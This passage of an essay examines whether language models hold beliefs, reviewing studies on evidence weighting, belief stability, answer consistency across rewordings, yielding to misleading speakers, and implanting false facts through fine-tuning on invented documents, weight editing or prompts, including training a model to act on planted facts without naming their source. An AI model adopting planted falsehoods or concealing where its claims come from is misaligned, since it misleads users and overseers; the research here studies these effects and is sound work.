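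The 0.43 for Leeds is ambiguous in the same way. One model might have reached it from a single web page and another from hundreds of pages that disagree. An invoice with a London address should change the first model's answer a lot and the second model's very little, but we can't tell from the two distributions which model is which.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current prediction the content of a belief and the number of new observations it is worth its weight. They gave language models evidence about a coin, either as a record that listed every outcome in order or as a summary that stated only the counts. They then added new tosses and fitted the formula

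p = c + aπ + Sκ

where p is the model's new prediction, π is the share of heads in the old evidence and κ is the share in the new. The slopes a and S show how much the prediction depends on each, and c is a constant. With m new tosses, the weight is m × a/S. For an ideal observer who has seen 64 tosses and then sees 16 more, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so the weight is 64. It should be 64 for a summary too, because the order of the tosses doesn't matter.

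None of the nine open-weight models, which had 8 to 397 billion parameters, behaved like this when they answered directly. Across the models, 64 observations were worth 20 to 53 as a record and 9 to 151 as a summary. The weights also depended on whether the model had to give the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses or the probability of heads on the next one:

| Model | Record, next hundred | Summary, next hundred | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
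|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Some of this could be reasonable, since an observer who suspects that the coin has changed should give the old tosses less weight, and one who doubts the summary should discount it. But neither suspicion explains why changing the question nearly tripled the weight that the largest model gave to the same summary.

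Li and colleagues also set predictions by steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the hidden states. Their vector was the average difference between the states for records with 75 percent heads and those with 25 percent. Adding it once at the end of a record gave two 8-billion-parameter models the intended prediction. After sixteen new tosses, at most 12 percent of the effect remained in one model and 24 percent in the other, compared with 42 and 43 percent when ordinary records had set the prediction. An equally long neutral passage about a library left the steered prediction in place, so the new evidence undid it. In Qwen3.8-27B, the steered prediction lasted as well as an ordinary one. An intervention that makes a model say "Leeds" could therefore have installed an answer that a single contrary document would remove.

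Their explanation is that the models don't keep a running count of the evidence, but re-estimate its weight each time from the text still available to them. When the models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, they gave 64 observations the weight of 58 to 67 in either form, and they used the written total even when they had miscounted.

All of these beliefs came from the prompt, whereas a model's information about Fennick would come from training, with no text to reread. Li and colleagues didn't test facts that a model learned by fine-tuning or editing. One could adapt their method by adding documents with a London address to the prompt one at a time and counting how many it takes to change the answer. The coin results suggest the count would depend on how the documents presented the address.

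### Beliefs that stay probable

Under the Lockean thesis, believing a claim requires only a high enough credence in it. Leitgeb (2014), in *The Stability Theory of Belief*, also requires that credence to stay high given new information. Leitgeb's *The Humean Thesis on Belief* describes belief as a "stably high degree of belief". The credence must stay above the threshold whichever possibility one learns is true, excluding those one already believes are false.

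At a threshold of 0.55, the Fennick model had three beliefs that can't all be true. Leitgeb's requirement removes two of them.

| Claim | Credence | Damaging possibility | Credence after learning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It isn't in Manchester | 0.81 | it is in London or Manchester | 0.67 |
| It isn't in London | 0.62 | it is in London or Manchester | 0.33 |
| It isn't in Leeds | 0.57 | it is in Leeds or Manchester | 0.31 |

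Only the first claim stays above 0.55, so the model can believe that Fennick is in Leeds or London. The same requirement deals with the lottery paradox. The chance that ticket 17 will lose is 99 percent, but it falls to 50 percent if we learn that the winner is 17 or 18.

Dies and colleagues turned this all-or-nothing test into a score. To score a belief P, they take the other statements, leave out those their probe labels false, and condition P on each of the rest in turn. The graded stability of P is the proportion of these statements for which P's estimated probability stays above the threshold. If "Fennick is in Leeds" stays above it for 80 of 100 statements, its graded stability is 0.8. To estimate the probability of P given a statement x, they run the sentence "Given x, P" through the model and apply another probe to its hidden states.

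The study covered 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. A statement's probability alone explained 39 to 47 percent of the variation in its stability, depending on the subject. Across different models, the same statements tended to be unusually stable for their probability.

Dies and colleagues then paired statements that had similar probabilities but different stability. The model labeled each statement true or false, then received three objections from a user who disagreed. The researchers measured how much the probability of the original label changed after each objection. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject (83.3 percent), that probability changed more on average for the less stable statements.

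The effects were small, with a median difference of between 1 and 3 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36 combinations. Movement includes increases in confidence, so a statement can move a lot without the model becoming less confident in it. The scores also depend on the probe and on the method used to estimate the conditional probabilities. Dies and colleagues point out that a false belief can be very stable.

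Most of the statements that follow "Given" are unrelated to the claim being tested. Learning that Surat is in India shouldn't affect anyone's confidence that Oslo is in Norway, so a drop may simply mean that the extra clause disturbed the probe. A score based only on relevant statements, such as "Fennick has an office in London", would be closer to Leitgeb's idea.

### Rewording the question

New wording carries no evidence about where a company is, so it should never change the answer. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested whether models' answers stay the same across wordings in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. They wrote 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact, such as "*Homeland* premiered on" and "*Homeland* originally aired on", and gave them to models that fill in a missing word. BERT-large, a Google model from 2018, gave the same answer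 to both wordings in 61 percent of pairs. Its answers matched more often for facts it got right in at least one wording (65 percent) than for the rest (48 percent).

They compared the models with a rule that always gives the most common answer for each kind of fact. The rule is perfectly consistent but is right 23 percent of the time. A model that placed every British company in London would answer just as consistently about Fennick, so consistency alone doesn't show that a model knows anything about the company.

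Newer models still change their answers when questions are reworded. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models gave at least two different answers to 15 to 30 percent of questions. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, used open-ended questions and deterministic decoding, so random sampling couldn't cause the differences. They tested 13 models, the most recent of which are now well behind the leading systems, on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. Average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 percentage points because gains on some questions offset losses on others. But in the worst cases, the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across wordings for 23 percent of questions, and 47 percent of questions received conflicting grades. Larger models and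 models that reasoned first were more consistent.

Conflicting grades don't always mean conflicting answers, because factual questions were graded "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". On one set, Qwen3 1.7B got about 1 percent of the original questions right but had conflicting grades on 47 percent, so most of its conflicts must have been between a wrong answer and no answer. Conversely, if a model answered "London" to one wording and "Manchester" to another, both would be graded incorrect and wouldn't count as a conflict.

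Faghih and colleagues take a right answer to at least one wording of a question as a sign that the model has the knowledge but can't always retrieve it. This is too generous, because more wordings also give a model more chances to guess right. When they had models reword a question before answering, six of seven gave more right answers. But rewording mainly made GPT-3.5 Turbo answer more often. Its right answers rose only from 9 to 12 percent, while its wrong ones rose from 40 to 68 percent.

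### Pressure from other speakers and documents

A model can give the same answer every time and still abandon it easily. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (*Illusions of Confidence?*, 2026) tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 995 questions that it had answered correctly in all 30 samples. Adding misleading context lowered its accuracy from 100 to 33.8 percent. For example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until other speakers in the prompt agreed on Jacob Palis.

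They suspected that an answer would hold up better if the model also knew related facts. Their score multiplies the frequency of the right answer by the geometric mean of the frequencies for its neighbors:

score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Suppose a model always answers "Leeds", names the right region 90 percent of the time and names the right postcode area 40 percent of the time. Its score is 1 × √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6. Qwen3 was tested with other speakers misleading it on questions it had always answered correctly. Its accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the 35 percent of questions with the highest scores and by 28.8 points on the 35 percent with the lowest, so related knowledge reduced the loss but didn't prevent it.

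Giving way can be reasonable. If three colleagues who had visited Fennick said that it was in London, a sensible person would at least check. A changed answer also doesn't prove that the model's belief has changed. Xu and colleagues modeled their test on Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which some people repeated a group's obviously wrong answer without believing it. We would learn more by removing the other speakers and asking again, or by seeing which city the model then uses in a different task.

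### Facts implanted by training or editing

If researchers make a model believe something false, they know where the belief came from and can test how far it reaches. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured this "belief depth" in *Believe It or Not*. A deep belief affects related tasks, survives scrutiny and resembles genuine knowledge in the model's hidden states.

Researchers tried three ways to implant false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They put persuasive text in the prompt, edited selected weights, or fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, that treated the fact as true. Then they gave the model tasks such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run.

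Editing selected weights did badly on almost every test. It often changed one consequence of a fact without changing the rest, so an edit that produces "Leeds" after one prompt may do little to the model's other answers. The persuasive prompts did well on related tasks, but their effect often collapsed when another model argued against the false fact over four turns. Models fine-tuned on the invented documents usually kept to the false fact, even when they were told in the prompt that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference.

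Facts that contradicted basic science were more fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. This is more like Schwitzgebel's in-between cases, such as Ellen and her Spanish nouns, than like being 50 percent sure.

Standard truth probes classified most facts implanted by prompts or documents as true, including many that the model gave up under pressure. Slocum and colleagues therefore trained stricter probes to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, including true ones implanted in the same way. The stricter probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. Detecting a falsehood this way doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. The invented documents used more words for surprise than ordinary web pages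 do, and the probes may have picked up on traces of that.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to get the same depth without training the model again for each fact. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by its fact in a marked part of the prompt. They then put new false facts in that part of the prompt and measured how often the model acted on them without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate rose from 0.09 before training to 0.86 after training on ten thousand facts. But when a user pushed back, the model gave up these facts more easily than models trained on each fact separately did.

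The untrained model often went along with a false fact while attributing it to the prompt, which looks more like accepting an assumption than believing it. Sutradhar and Roger discouraged this with further training that rewarded the model for acting on the fact without ever citing its source. They acknowledge that this makes their test harder to trust, because the reward and the test measure nearly the same thing. The model might have learned to believe the facts, or only to stop mentioning where they came from. They also checked the hidden states for signs of words such as "false" and "wrong" while the model answered, and found them common in the untrained model and rare in the trained models. This is some evidence against concealed disbelief, though a model could represent a fact as false in a form this method can't detect.

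### Weak and stable, or strong and fragile

Suppose a steady model has a credence of 0.43 in Leeds however we word the question, and still ranks Leeds above London after a user objects. A fragile model gives "Leeds" a probability of 0.95 after one prompt, but answers "London" when we reword the question or as soon as anyone disagrees.

On Leitgeb's theory, neither model believes that Fennick is in Leeds. The steady model's credence of 0.43 is too low for full belief, however stable it is, and the fragile model's credence doesn't last. The steady model can still believe that the company is in Leeds or London.

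The steady model has a better claim to a belief than the fragile model if believing something only means thinking it is the best answer. "Leeds" is the steady model's best answer every time, whereas the fragile model's best answer depends on how we ask. This is the strongest case for calling a low-confidence answer a belief, but we also need evidence that the answer is about Fennick in particular, since a model that gives "London" for every British company is just as steady.

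The dispositional account, as explained earlier, would treat the steady model as merely uncertain and the fragile one as a case of in-between belief.

On the credal account, the reason for a change matters more than its size. A credence of 0.95 based on one web page ought to fall when a better source gives another address, and a model whose credence stayed the same would be less rational. A bare objection from a user is weak evidence and should have a small effect. Rewording the question isn't evidence. If it takes the model from 0.95 for "Leeds" to 0.95 for "London", no single number is its credence, and averaging the two would make the model look uncertain when it is confident under each wording.

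Representationalists have a reason to take the fragile model more seriously. It might keep a representation of Fennick in Leeds while another speaker's claim controls what it says, much as people in Asch's experiments could say one thing and believe another. To support this, researchers would have to show that the representation persisted after the model changed its answer and continued to guide other tasks.

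People who think the probabilities concern only text expect a model's answers to change easily. If three speakers in a document have said "London", a fourth probably will too, so the model should predict "London" more strongly. Deeply implanted facts are harder for them to explain, because training on documents about cakes changed how a model wrote code for an oven. They can describe this as a wider change in the text the model produces, but the wider the change, the less clear it is what further behavior a belief would add.

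*Pluralism about belief states*, a reply to Leitgeb, questions whether one kind of state has to do everything philosophers expect of belief. There may be several kinds, each doing some of it. The steady model could then have the kind that amounts to thinking Fennick is in Leeds without the kind that amounts to being sure of it.
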